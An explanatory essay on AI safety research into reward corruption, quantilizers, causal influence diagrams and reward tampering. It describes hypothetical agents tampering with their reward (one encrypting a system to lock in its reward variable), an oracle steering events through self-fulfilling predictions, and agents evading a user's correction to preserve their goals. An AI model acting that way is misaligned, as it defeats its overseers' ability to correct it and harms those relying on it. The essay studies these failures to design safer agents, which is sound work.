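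The counterexample refutes the claim that CIRL agents are immune, but it works only if the person is powerless in the kitchen and the robot is unsure how well the signals work. Everitt and colleagues concede that a corrupt state is much simpler to construct for ordinary reinforcement learning, and that CIRL agents may therefore be less vulnerable. They recommend combining sources of information, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgments. Decoupling returned in 2020 in a different form, decoupled approval, where the feedback concerns an action other than the one the agent takes.

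### Quantilization

An agent that learns from stories is harder to build than one that learns from a reward signal. The second remedy requires no additional data, because the agent just optimizes less aggressively for the rewards it has already observed.

Quantilization comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top n percent of some base distribution. The base distribution might be the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. If a human would take some disastrous action one time in a million, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent takes it at most one time in 100,000, because discarding nine tenths of the distribution makes any remaining action at most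 ten times as likely. Taylor showed that the expected harm is also at most ten times that of the base distribution, and that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition is dangerous because the factor of ten applies to each choice, so a particular sequence of five actions can become up to 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

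Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to corrupt rewards by giving every state the same weight and using a reward level δ as the threshold. Their δ-quantilizing agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks at random one of the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. In the five-state world with δ = 0.6, it picks from states 3, 4 and 5. Its expected true reward per step is 0.8 in world A, 0.53 in B and 0.6 in C, so its largest regret in these three worlds is 0.47. The agent that maximizes observed reward has a regret of 0.8 in world B.

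The general bound takes three steps. Let |S| be the number of states, none of them known to be safe, and let N be the number of states on the agent's list.

1. At most q of the listed states are corrupt, and at worst these are worth 0. The others are worth at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ(1 − q/N).
2. Under the high-reward condition, at most a fraction δ of all states have a true reward below δ. So N is at least (1 − δ)|S|, and the expected true reward is at least δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).
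3. Write k for the fraction of corrupt states, q/|S|, and x for 1 − δ. The expression becomes (1 − x)(1 − k/x) = 1 + k − x − k/x, which is largest when x = √k. Its value is then (1 − √k)².

No policy can earn more than 1 per step. With δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), the average regret in the long run is therefore at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

(The second step ignores corrupt states that look worse than they are and so drop off the list. The bound survives, because every state hidden in this way uses up one of the q corruptions.)

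If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. This bound rises to 0.19 at 1 percent and 0.53 at 10 percent. With two corrupt states out of 100, the bound is 0.26, whereas the RL and CR agents can lose 0.99. The guarantee can be useless in a small world. With two corrupt states out of five, the bound is 0.86, which is worse than the 0.8 that the simple reward maximizer loses.

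Randomness helps here because a maximizer would go to the corrupt states. If those states were scattered at random, choosing at random would not help. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on random inputs but slow on certain unlucky ones, so shuffling the input first makes it more reliable.

But the bound is an average over the agent's random choice, and the agent makes that choice only once. With 0.1 percent of the states corrupt, the list can be as short as 3.2 percent of all states, so the agent may be about 32 times as likely to choose a corrupt state as it would be if it chose uniformly from all states. Up to 3 robots in 100 could then settle in a corrupt state and never leave. That may be acceptable for a cleaning robot, but hardly for a system whose corrupt states are catastrophic. The protection also depends on how the designer divides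 the world into states. If the shower counts as one state and the kitchen as fifty, the robot is unlikely to choose the shower, but dividing the shower into more states raises that chance.

### Random actions and random policies

Many learning algorithms include randomness. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best, but takes a random one with a small probability ε. A softmax agent can take any action, but is more likely to take those that look better. Neither is protected in the way a quantilizer is, because both randomize over actions, and many actions can lead to the same corrupt state.

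Suppose one action out of 100 leads to an honest state with a reward of 0.99, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that acts at random spends 99 percent of its time in the corrupt state, and one that favors higher observed rewards spends even more time there. Either agent's regret is at least 0.98, so adjusting the amount of randomness doesn't help. A quantilizer with a threshold of 0.5, for example, counts both states as good, picks between them with equal probability, and has an expected regret of about 0.5.

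The same problem arises when the agent can't stay in one place and has to choose among policies, because many policies might collect their reward from one corrupt state by different routes. The general version of the quantilizer therefore tracks where each policy's reward comes from. A state's contribution to a policy is the long-run fraction of time the policy spends there, times the observed reward. A set of m states supports a policy at level δ if each state contributes at least δ/m. If a policy divides its time equally among four states with observed rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, the second and fourth states contribute ¼ each, so together they support the policy at level ½.

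The agent chooses non-overlapping sets of states, each supporting some policy at level δ, to cover as many states as possible. It then picks a covered state at random and follows the policy supported by that state's set. Policies with wide support are more likely to be picked, and it would take several corrupt states to ruin one. The regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − q/N), where N is now the number of covered states.

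This version doesn't need the high-reward condition or the ability to stay put, but its guarantee is often weak. An agent that travels between rewards spends little time at any of them, so δ has to be low. In the four-state loop, the bound is ½ even if nothing is corrupt. The procedure is also impractical, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because it evaluates every policy that depends only on the current state. With 25 states and four actions, there are about 10¹⁵ such policies, not counting randomized ones.

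### The gridworld results

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantilizer on the same 25-tile grid where Q-learning earned a true reward of only 0.0085. They tried one, two and four goal tiles and three values of δ, with 100 runs of a million steps for each combination.

It is easy to work out what the quantilizer should earn. All three thresholds lie between the reward of an empty tile (0.1) and that of a goal tile (0.9), so the list should always contain the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. With g goals, a uniform choice gives an average true reward of 0.9 × g/(g + 1). The table compares this with the averages from the experiment:

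| Goal tiles | Uniform choice | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

With two and four goals, the results match the prediction well, given that chance alone typically moves an average of 100 such runs by about 0.04. The variation between runs also fits. With four goals, the standard deviation was between 0.32 and 0.39, and a uniform choice would give 0.36, because about one run in five would end on the corrupt tile and earn almost nothing. Softmax did much worse on the same grid, with a true reward of 0.111, little more than an empty tile is worth. It spent over half its time on the corrupt tile.

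With one goal, the quantilizer's measured reward falls below the theoretical guarantee. At δ = 0.8, the recommended value from the formula 1 − √(1/25), it earned 0.049. The first step of the proof alone guarantees 0.8 × (1 − ½) = 0.4, and that step doesn't depend on the high-reward condition, which this grid violates. Bad luck is also an implausible explanation, because 100 runs with an even chance of success would almost never average below 0.3.

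Everitt and colleagues don't explain the result, and there is no explanation in the documentation of the software they used, *AIXIjs* by Aslanides. The true reward falls as the threshold rises, although all three thresholds should admit the same two tiles. This would happen if the agent sometimes underestimated the goal tile's reward and left it off the list, but that is a guess and doesn't explain why the runs with more goals went as predicted.

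## The move to causal influence diagrams in 2019

In the 2017 model, the corruption function never changes. In the gridworld experiments, for example, one tile was corrupt from the start, and the agent could not repair it or corrupt another. Everitt and colleagues described this as a tacit assumption, which an agent would break if it built a "delusion box" around itself to control everything it observes.

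The state can record what the agent has done to its equipment, as in the house with the broken sensor, but this adds corrupt states without explaining them. Suppose one robot stands in the shower while another rewrites the program that computes its reward. Both observe a reward of 1 and receive a true reward of 0, so they have the same regret. The first robot needs a waterproof sensor, while the second needs a different objective or a reward program it can't reach. Regret doesn't show which part of the system failed or whether the agent had anything to gain by interfering with it.

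### Putting the objective into the graph

The change of approach began with Everitt's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, completed at the Australian National University in May 2018, and a technical report he and Hutter released a month later. Both works used causal graphs, and in their 2019 paper on incentives, Everitt and colleagues describe them as a first step toward treating several reward tampering problems together.

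In the technical report, Everitt and Hutter gave separate nodes to the state of the world, the agent's observation, the reward function and the reward signal. A green arrow from the agent's action to the state marks the influence that the designers intend, and red arrows from the action to the other three nodes mark unintended ones. The report gives a hypothetical example of each unintended influence. An automated system administrator tampers with its reward signal when it notices a variable in memory that matches its reward, raises it, and begins encrypting the system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again. An agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer changes its reward function by writing an update of its own. A surveillance system rewarded for low crime changes its observation by short-circuiting its cameras.

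The 2017 corruption function took only the state and the true reward as inputs. When the 2018 report models damage to the agent's own policy, the function also depends on the agent's action, so the model now includes a cause of the corruption. The report also proposes looking for problems by going through the graph node by node and asking whether each node could be wrong from the start and whether the agent could change it. Ortega, who helped with the graphs, had suggested developing a general method, and he became a co-author of the first paper on influence diagrams.

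A red arrow shows that the agent can affect its reward function, but not whether it would gain by doing so. That depends on what the agent maximizes, which an ordinary causal graph does not represent. An agent that maximizes its future reward signals has the same graph as one that evaluates simulated futures with its present reward function (later called current-RF optimization), though only the first gains from rewriting the function. Everitt and Hutter had to prove this difference in separate theorems.

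Decision analysis already had a notation that includes objectives. Ronald Howard and James Matheson had developed influence diagrams to model decision problems, and published them in 1984. Researchers in that tradition often required arrows to be causal only downstream of a decision. In a causal influence diagram (CID), every arrow is causal in Pearl's sense. The diagram contains:

- decision nodes, which represent the agent's choices;
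- utility nodes, which represent the numbers whose sum the agent maximizes;
- chance nodes, which represent everything else.

An arrow into a decision node is an information link, usually drawn as a dotted line. The agent can base a decision only on the nodes that have links to that decision.

The diagram specifies only the structure. To calculate anything, a modeler adds a finite set of possible values for each node and, for every node except the decisions, a probability distribution given its parents. A policy π then fills the gap by giving the probability of each decision d for every combination of values the agent might observe. Its value is

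V(π) = E[sum of the utility nodes | π],

and an optimal policy has the highest value, V*. This assumes an agent that knows all the probabilities. For an agent that has to learn them, one adds a node Θ that determines the unknown probabilities, and gives it no information link to any decision.

### Reading information off a diagram

Everitt and colleagues explain their theory with a machine-learning system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is. The system can't measure that, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker. They extend the example over several diagrams, which together contain these arrows:

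- physical activity → fitness, step count and dirty gym clothes
- tracker designer → tracker firmware → step count → estimated walking distance
- calorie recommendation → fitness
- information links from the step count, the firmware and the estimated walking distance to the recommendation

The recommendation is the decision and fitness is the utility. To find out which variables are worth observing, one has to know which of them carry information about fitness beyond what the system already has. Pearl's test for this is d-separation. Take any path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and look at every three consecutive nodes on it:

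- In a chain, A → B → C, information passes unless one already knows B. The tracker's designer affects the step count only through the firmware, so the designer's name adds nothing once the system knows the firmware.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, information also passes unless one already knows B. Dirty gym clothes suggest an active user and therefore a fitter one, but they are uninformative about fitness if one knows how active the user was.
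- In a collider, A → B ← C, information passes only if one knows B or something downstream of it. Firmware and physical activity are unrelated until the tracker reads 10,000 steps. That reading then means one thing if the firmware counts correctly and another if it counts every step twice.

Pearl's burglar alarm example illustrates how colliders work. After the alarm rings, the chance of a burglar is about 34 percent. News of an earthquake brings it back down to 1 percent, although earthquakes have no effect on burglars.

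A path is active if information passes at every step, and blocked otherwise. Two nodes are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and d-connected otherwise. D-separated variables are independent whatever the probabilities in the model, while d-connected variables are dependent for at least some choice of probabilities.

### Observation and intervention incentives

The 2019 paper builds two definitions on this test, both of which the group had replaced by 2021. The first is the observation incentive. Take a variable X that is not downstream of the decision D. The agent has an observation incentive for X if

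V*(with a link X → D) > V*(without that link).

This is Howard's value of information from 1966. In a simplified example without the firmware and the walking distance, suppose the user is equally likely to be active or sedentary, and fitness is 1 if the recommended intake suits the user and 0 if it doesn't. With no data, the system can achieve an expected fitness of at most 0.5. A step count that identifies the type of user correctly 80 percent of the time raises this to 0.8, and observing physical activity directly would raise it to 1. The system therefore has an observation incentive for both the step count and physical activity.

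The graphical criterion can be applied without numbers. The diagram allows an observation incentive for X exactly when, given D and the agent's other observations, an active path connects X to some utility node downstream of D. The estimated walking distance does not meet this criterion, because the tracker computes it from the step count alone, which the system already has.

An intervention incentive concerns control. Decision analysts had asked what a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable. Formally, the agent may replace the distribution of X given its parents with any other distribution c, and it has an intervention incentive on X if

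max V(π, c) > max V(π),

where the left side takes the best combination of policy and replacement. Everitt and colleagues allow a new distribution, not just a fixed value, for a good reason. If the wizard fixed the step count at 10,000, the count would become useless and the system would fall back to 0.5. If the wizard made the count match the user's activity exactly, the system would reach 1.

Applying the graphical criterion starts with deleting the information links from observations that fail the observation test. The diagram is compatible with an intervention incentive on X if and only if a directed path still leads from X to a utility node. The agent gains by controlling X directly if that path avoids the decision, but the gain may come from better information if the path runs through it.

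| Variable | Observation incentive | Intervention incentive | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | Possible | Possible | It affects fitness directly |
| Step count | Possible | Possible | It is evidence of activity, and a more accurate count is better evidence |
| Tracker firmware | Possible | Possible | The system needs it to interpret the count, and an upgrade improves the count |
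| Tracker designer | None | Possible | The system already knows the firmware, but a better designer could have written better firmware |
| Dirty gym clothes | Possible | None | They are evidence of activity, but soiling them makes nobody fitter |
| Estimated walking distance | None | None | It adds nothing to the step count |

An intervention incentive need not lead to any action. There is one on the tracker designer, for example, but no arrow runs from the recommendation to the designer, so within the model the system can't influence the designer. An intervention incentive suggests an instrumental goal only if the variable is downstream of the agent's decision.

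Everitt and colleagues also applied the observation test to a dispute about discrimination. The University of California, Berkeley, had admitted a higher proportion of men than of women, because women applied to more competitive departments. Consider two hypothetical universities that both base admission on department choice, one to fill each department with the right number of students and the other as a covert proxy for gender. The causal path from gender through department choice to admission is the same at both. But when the diagrams include the universities' objectives, only the second is compatible with an observation incentive for gender. The method is limited because an outsider may not know a university's real objective. The developers of a machine-learning system are better placed, because they choose its training objective.

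### Why a diagram can show only absence

The table uses "possible" and "none" because only "none" is conclusive. If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, changing X can't change the utility, whatever the probabilities. If a path exists, the theorem guarantees only that some choice of probabilities produces an incentive.

The proof constructs such a choice, though a rather artificial one. In the firmware example, physical activity and firmware are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, the step count is their product, and fitness is the recommendation (also 1 or −1) times the activity. Without the firmware version, the step count gives no information about activity, so every recommendation has an average fitness of 0. With it, the system can multiply the two readings to recover the activity, choose the matching recommendation and get a fitness of 1 every time. No real tracker works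 like this, and one with firmware so reliable that knowing the version doesn't help might have the same diagram.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can overestimate incentives. They think the problem may be small, because Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and they expect a similar result to hold for incentives. This seems too optimistic for observation incentives. If the only options are a normal diet and a starvation diet, and the normal diet is far better for active and sedentary users alike, the step count never changes the recommendation, even though it is informative about fitness. Slightly different probabilities wouldn't alter that, so such exceptions are not rare coincidences.

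The negative verdict has a different weakness because it depends on the diagram being complete. In 2014 a player showed that the right sequence of moves in Super Mario World makes the game run arbitrary code. A designer drawing a diagram for a game-playing agent would probably leave out an arrow from the controller to the program that computes the score, and would then wrongly conclude that the agent can't influence that program.

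### Question-answering systems

An AI system that only answers questions can still influence events, because people act on its answers. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. This can happen even though such a system needs no long-term goals and seems safer than one that acts in the world.

Suppose the system receives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The company has a 5 percent chance of failing if the system predicts survival, and a 98 percent chance if it predicts bankruptcy. Predicting survival has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and predicting bankruptcy has an expected reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so the system does better by predicting bankruptcy and making the company likely to fail. In the diagram, the answer affects the reward both directly and through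 the state of the world. The second path lets the system influence the world state, which makes an intervention incentive possible.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle (2017) removes the problem by tossing a biased coin after the user submits a question:

- In read mode, people read the answer and the reward is 0 whether or not the answer is correct. This cuts the arrows into the reward, so the system gains nothing by influencing the world.
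- In reward mode, nobody reads the answer. A machine later compares it with what happened and gives a reward of 1 or −1. This cuts the arrow from the answer to the world, so the system can't influence what it would gain from influencing.

In the bankruptcy example, only reward mode affects which answer is better. In that mode, the company's chance of failing stays at 5 percent, so predicting survival still has an expected reward of 0.90, but predicting bankruptcy now has an expected reward of −0.90. The system therefore predicts survival even if reward mode occurs only 1 percent of the time.

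The design has drawbacks that the diagrams don't show. The user gets no answer in reward mode, and the answers in read mode predict what would happen if nobody read them. For a stock price that many people trade on, such a forecast could be quite wrong. The system must also be unable to detect which mode it is in, since it would have no incentive to give a true answer in read mode. The analysis covers only one question at a time. If the system maximized its total reward over many questions, an answer in read mode could influence the world in ways that make later questions easier.

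### Rival safety proposals in one notation

In June 2019 Everitt, Kumar, Krakovna and Legg redrew the best-known proposals for safe advanced AI as influence diagrams, in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). The proposals came from different groups with different vocabularies, and it was often hard to see where they disagreed. The main differences concern what determines the reward and how the agent's choice affects it:

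| Proposal | What determines the reward | Paths from the agent's choice to its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | A fixed function of the state | Through the state |
| Reward modeling | A model trained on human feedback | Through the state, and through the feedback |
| Cooperative inverse RL (CIRL) | The person's actual preferences | Through the state, which the person's actions also affect |
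| Supervised learning | Agreement with an independent label | Direct only |
| Counterfactual oracle | Agreement with events in a world where nobody reads the answer | Direct only |
| Debate | A user's judgment of two competing systems | Through the user's judgment |

Reward modeling and CIRL both learn what a person wants, but they differ in how the person's preferences affect the reward. In CIRL, an arrow runs directly from the preferences to the reward. The agent never sees the reward, and may still be unsure at the end of an episode how much it has received. In reward modeling, the preferences affect the reward only through the feedback data, which depends on what the agent has done. Under the intervention criterion, the agent may therefore have an incentive to influence the feedback. A CIRL agent might also gain by influencing the person's actions, since these change the state, but it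 can't change which states are good.

This is weaker support for CIRL than it may seem. In the 2017 counterexample, the robot settled in the shower because it misread the person's signals, though it had nothing to gain from misreading them. A CID can show that an agent has no incentive to tamper, but the agent could still make this kind of mistake.

The diagrams distinguish between kinds of question-answering systems that are easy to confuse. In supervised learning, the labels normally exist before the system answers, so the diagram has no path from the answer to the label. After deployment, the system still acts as if its answers had no effect on events, even if they do. But if a stock-price predictor trains on prices recorded after people have traded on its predictions, its answers affect its labels. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed for questions whose answers nobody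 can check directly, two systems argue and the one that convinces the user receives the reward. This design deliberately gives each system an incentive to sway the user, and relies on an opponent with the opposite incentive as a safeguard.

Some proposals fit the notation badly. Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services would replace a single powerful agent with many narrow services. Each service can have its own decision and utility nodes, but the collection as a whole has no obvious objective. For proposals that use earlier AI systems to help train later ones, the four authors treated the earlier systems as a detail of the training process, because modeling them as agents complicated the diagrams and added little insight.

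Safety researchers already knew about self-fulfilling prophecies and about agents that interfere with their rewards, and the comparison uncovered no new way for any of these proposals to fail. It gave researchers a common format for checking new designs for the same faults, though the result depends on how finely the modeler divides the world into nodes. The standard diagram of an MDP has one node for the state at each time step and none for the reward function, which is assumed never to change, so the diagram can't show an incentive to alter that function. In reality a physical system computes the reward, and the agent may be able to modify that system. When the four authors added a node for the reward function's parameters at each time step, a path appeared from the agent's actions through the reward function to the reward.

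## Tampering with the reward function, and optimizing the current one

The tampering paper, whose first version appeared two months after the comparison of safety proposals, is mainly about the path from an agent's actions through its reward function to its reward. Everitt and colleagues looked for a way to remove this path by changing what the agent maximizes. They didn't want to rely on isolating or encrypting the reward function, because they expected a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defenses.

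### From corruption to tampering

In the 2017 model, every gap between true and observed reward counted as corruption. The tampering paper has a narrower scope. Everitt and colleagues distinguish reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in its reward function, from reward tampering, in which it changes the process that produces the reward.

One of their examples of gaming is an elevator whose reward is minus the total time that people spend waiting. The elevator picks people up quickly but gains nothing by letting them out. If the designers also subtract travel time, it serves the lower floors well but neglects the upper ones when busy. Squaring the times, so that one very long trip is penalized more than several short ones, produces sensible behavior. The elevator never interferes with the program that adds up the minutes, whereas an agent that used the bug in Super Mario World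 to run its own code and rewrite the score would be tampering.

The elevator needed a better reward function, but an agent may tamper with its reward function even when that function is good. It does so because its objective gives it credit for replacing the function with one that is easier to satisfy. Designers can therefore hope to prevent tampering by redesigning the objective, even if they don't know how to write a flawless reward function. However, preventing tampering doesn't fix a reward function that was flawed from the start, such as the one that kept the boat in its lagoon.

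The boundary of reward tampering is not completely sharp. The same edit to a reward program is tampering if the agent makes it, a correction if the user does, and an accident if a falling rock does, so the definition depends on a judgment about whose influence is appropriate. Everitt and colleagues also concede that feeding a fake picture to a reward function, which they treat as tampering with its input, could count as a special case of gaming.

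### A reward function that the agent can change

Everitt and colleagues model tampering by splitting the state of an MDP into two parts. S is the ordinary state of the world, and Θ is a set of parameters that determines how the reward function evaluates S. Both can change between steps, and the agent's actions can affect both. The observed reward at step t is R(S_t; Θ_t).

On the grid with rocks and diamonds, Θ consists of two numbers, and the observed reward is

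R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Initially Θ_diamond is 1 and Θ_rock is −1, which is what the user wants. But each parameter has its own tile on the grid and switches between 1 and −1 when the agent steps on that tile. The tiles stand for a reward program running on a computer within the agent's reach.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps. An honest agent gets the diamond into the goal area at step 6 and receives 1 at each of the last 15 steps. A tampering agent first walks to the rock tile, so its diamond arrives only at step 10, but at step 14 it adds a rock that now also pays 1. The totals depend on which parameters one uses to add up the rewards:

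| Plan | Total with the parameters in force at each step | Total with the initial parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in the diamond | 15 | 15 |
| Switch the rock parameter, then bring in the diamond and a rock | 18 | 4 |

A standard reinforcement learner compares the totals in the middle column and chooses to tamper. In the causal influence diagram, its first action, A₁, can affect later rewards through two kinds of path. Paths that go only through the ordinary state represent pushing objects around, and paths through Θ represent tampering.

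### Changing the objective

At step k, the standard agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over the remaining steps t.

Everitt and colleagues replace this with

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k).

The only difference is the last subscript. In current-RF optimization, the agent still predicts how the world will develop, but evaluates every predicted state with the parameters in place when it chooses its action. In the example, the agent compares the totals in the right-hand column and goes straight for the diamond. It might be better off if its current parameters were different, but they were in place before it chose its action, so it can't affect them, and the diagram has no arrow from A₁ to Θ₁.

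The agent needs what Everitt and colleagues call query access to its reward function, meaning that it can compute the reward of a state without visiting it. This is often feasible because the reward function is usually a computer program. But the agent's predictions must be in a form that the program can evaluate. A program that scores camera images, for example, cannot score predictions that contain only the positions of objects. Designers can solve this by training the reward function on the agent's own representation of the world, or by having the agent predict images.

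Planning with a model of the world is not enough by itself to prevent reward tampering. Many agents also learn a model of their reward from the signal they have received, which can look deceptively similar to current-RF optimization. But once the agent has accidentally stepped on the rock tile a few times, a good model of the reward signal will predict high rewards for tampering, and the agent will seek them out. The current reward function makes no such prediction because it only evaluates rocks and diamonds.

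Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes a small experiment with another version of the grid. It borrows a mechanic from the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which words on the board determine the rules and the player can push the words. Diamonds are rewarded at first, but there are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent can earn more by pushing the reward word until rocks are rewarded instead. The standard agent quickly discovered this. The current-RF agent didn't tamper, so it earned less reward but was much better at collecting diamonds.

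The experimental agent learned one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for diamonds, and the current rule determined which one it maximized. It didn't plan ahead with a model. Learning a separate value function for each goal works well on a grid with two kinds of object, but the designers had to list every goal the agent might have in advance. Everitt and colleagues thought that most model-based algorithms could be converted to current-RF optimization fairly easily, and expected more trouble with model-free ones.

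### Planning for a change of mind

If the parameters change during an episode, a current-RF agent's goal changes too. It may push rocks into the goal area for ten steps and then, under new parameters, spend the next ten removing them to make room for diamonds. Economists and decision theorists call such behavior time-inconsistent. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of current-RF agent by whether they take possible parameter changes into account.

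A TI-considering agent treats its later selves almost as other agents with their own goals. It plans backwards from the last step, working out what its later self would do in each possible state under each setting of the parameters, and chooses its present action based on those predictions. On the grid, two parameters with two values each give four settings, so the agent has to plan for four possible later selves in every state.

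A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will keep pursuing its current reward function to the end. This assumption is built into its objective, so the agent can plan this way even when it knows the assumption is false.

Suppose the shortest route to the diamond crosses the rock tile and gets the diamond into the goal area at step 5, one step sooner than the honest plan above. The TI-ignoring agent expects a total of 16 from this shortcut and 15 from the detour, so it takes the shortcut. Crossing the tile changes the reward parameters so that rocks now earn reward, and the agent later brings in a rock at step 10. Under the initial parameters, the total is only 5. A TI-considering agent foresees this and takes the detour.

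The TI-considering agent looks like the better design until the initial reward function contains a mistake. Suppose that rocks pay 1 and diamonds −1, and that the user, who wants diamonds, is walking across the grid to correct the parameters. The three agents now behave quite differently:

| Agent | Treatment of the reward function | Objects it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to 1 | Rocks and diamonds |
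| TI-considering | Avoids the user, so the parameters stay wrong | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Lets the user correct the parameters | Diamonds |

The TI-considering agent avoids the user because a correction would make its later self gather diamonds, which count as losses under its current parameters. If dodging the user delays its first rock from step 5 to step 8, that rock still brings in 13 over the episode. The TI-ignoring agent assumes it will gather rocks whatever the user does, so it compares 13 with the 16 it would get without dodging, and doesn't dodge.

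The influence diagrams explain both choices. For the TI-considering agent, a path runs from the first action, A₁, through the next parameters, Θ₂, to the next action, A₂, and then through the state to the rewards that A₁ is meant to maximize. The agent can therefore increase those rewards by using A₁ to keep the parameters unchanged. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, when he claimed that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve that goal. The TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will choose A₂ to pursue the old parameters, whatever Θ₂ is. Its diagram therefore needs no link from Θ₂ to A₂, and removing that link removes the path.

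### How much correction an indifferent agent allows

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it. Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and others, and divided it into weak and strong forms. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to stop the user from changing its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to keep the user's means of correction working, and to avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user might later object to.

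The TI-ignoring agent is corrigible only in the weak sense. It doesn't resist correction, but it won't repair the radio link needed to receive one. Suppose it can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The user wants only a million diamonds, and the agent may understand people well enough to predict this. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function rewards every diamond. After the millionth, the user corrects the agent, but neither of them can stop the process. Correcting the agent also doesn't correct any helper agents it has built.

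An indifferent agent would let a vandal change the parameters as readily as it would let the user, whereas the TI-considering agent would resist both. To resist vandals and still accept the user's corrections, an agent would need to tell the two kinds of change apart.

Designers could use the reward function to supply some of the caution that the TI-ignoring agent lacks. For example, a penalty for stepping on the parameter tiles would keep the agent off them. Such a penalty takes one line of code on the grid, but Everitt and colleagues leave open whether anyone can write such penalties reliably for a complicated environment. They think experiments are probably the best way to find out.

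They consider the choice between the two designs much easier when the agent learns its reward function from people while it works. In another version of the grid, the agent doesn't know at first whether it should gather rocks, diamonds or both. It can ask an expert, who gives the right answer, or a fool, who always rewards both by setting both parameters to 1. A standard agent usually gets more reward by asking the fool. If the expert and the fool chase the agent to give their opinions, a TI-considering agent runs from both. Once the expert has caught it, it runs only from the fool, and if the fool catches it first, it runs only from the expert. In each case it protects the reward function it already has, which is a problem because it is supposed to be learning.

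The TI-ignoring agent avoids neither. It wanders until it meets one of them, and Everitt and colleagues arranged the grid so that this is much more likely to be the expert. They add that designers of real systems should make sure that correct feedback is much more likely than incorrect feedback. This is a considerable demand, because the agent does nothing to make correct feedback more likely. Later designs give the agent an incentive to get accurate feedback, but they require stronger assumptions about how the feedback arises.

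An agent can ignore changes to one part of itself and plan for changes to another. For example, it could defend its beliefs about the world against damage while leaving its reward function open to correction. A TI-ignoring agent wouldn't resist becoming a TI-considering one, but a TI-considering agent would resist the reverse change, because its later selves would no longer protect its goal. Designers also have to make sure that a TI-ignoring agent doesn't learn to anticipate the effects of a changed reward function, and the choice of learning algorithm seems to affect whether it does.

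### Three assumptions

The claim that a TI-ignoring agent gains nothing by changing its reward function depends on three assumptions. In the 2021 version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based.

A private reward function affects the world only through the agent's own choices. In symbols,

T(S_{t+1} | S_t, Θ_t, A_t) = T(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t).

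The assumption fails if someone else can read the reward function and respond to it. In open-source game theory, which studies agents that can inspect one another's code, changing one's own reward function can be essential to making a good contract. Suppose a neighbor will lend the agent a cart only after checking that the agent's reward function penalizes theft. Adding the penalty gets the agent the cart, which lets it collect more diamonds, so even a TI-ignoring agent has a reason to edit its reward function. The diagram now contains a path from the action through Θ to the state that bypasses the agent's later choices.

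A reward function is uninformative if the agent can learn nothing useful from it about the rest of the world. This condition can fail when the person who updates the function knows more than the agent does. Suppose the user hears that a tunnel is about to flood and lowers the reward for storing diamonds there. The agent can infer the danger from the change. Knowing the new parameters can then help the agent choose later actions, so the link from Θ₂ to A₂ is no longer irrelevant, and the agent may gain by influencing how much the parameters reveal.

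A state-based reward function evaluates only the ordinary state S, not the future values of Θ. A well-meaning designer could easily break this condition by penalizing any edit to the reward program. The agent's current reward function would then give it a direct reason to keep the user away from the program, and ignoring later changes in its own goals would no longer make it corrigible. The penalty for stepping on a parameter tile is safer, because it depends on where the agent stands and doesn't apply when the user changes the parameters.

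Privacy is a reasonable approximation for a robot that works alone, but less so for software agents that bargain with one another or publish their code. Designers who write the reward function themselves have at least some control over whether the state-based assumption holds. If the function is instead a neural network trained on people's judgments, it could come to depend on evidence that someone has changed it, and the designers might not notice.

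### An old idea under several names

Everitt and colleagues say the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was perhaps the first to encounter the problem, and they credit him with the solution. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. Before each rewrite, the program must prove that making the change now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The proof uses the current utility function, so a rewrite that replaced this function with a constant would fail the test unless it also did well under the current function.

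This protects only the utility function the designer chose. In Schmidhuber's standard example, utility is the expected sum of future reward inputs. A machine with that goal has a reason to keep it, and may well be able to prove that seizing control of the source of its rewards is useful. Current-RF optimization needs a function that evaluates the world rather than the incoming signal.

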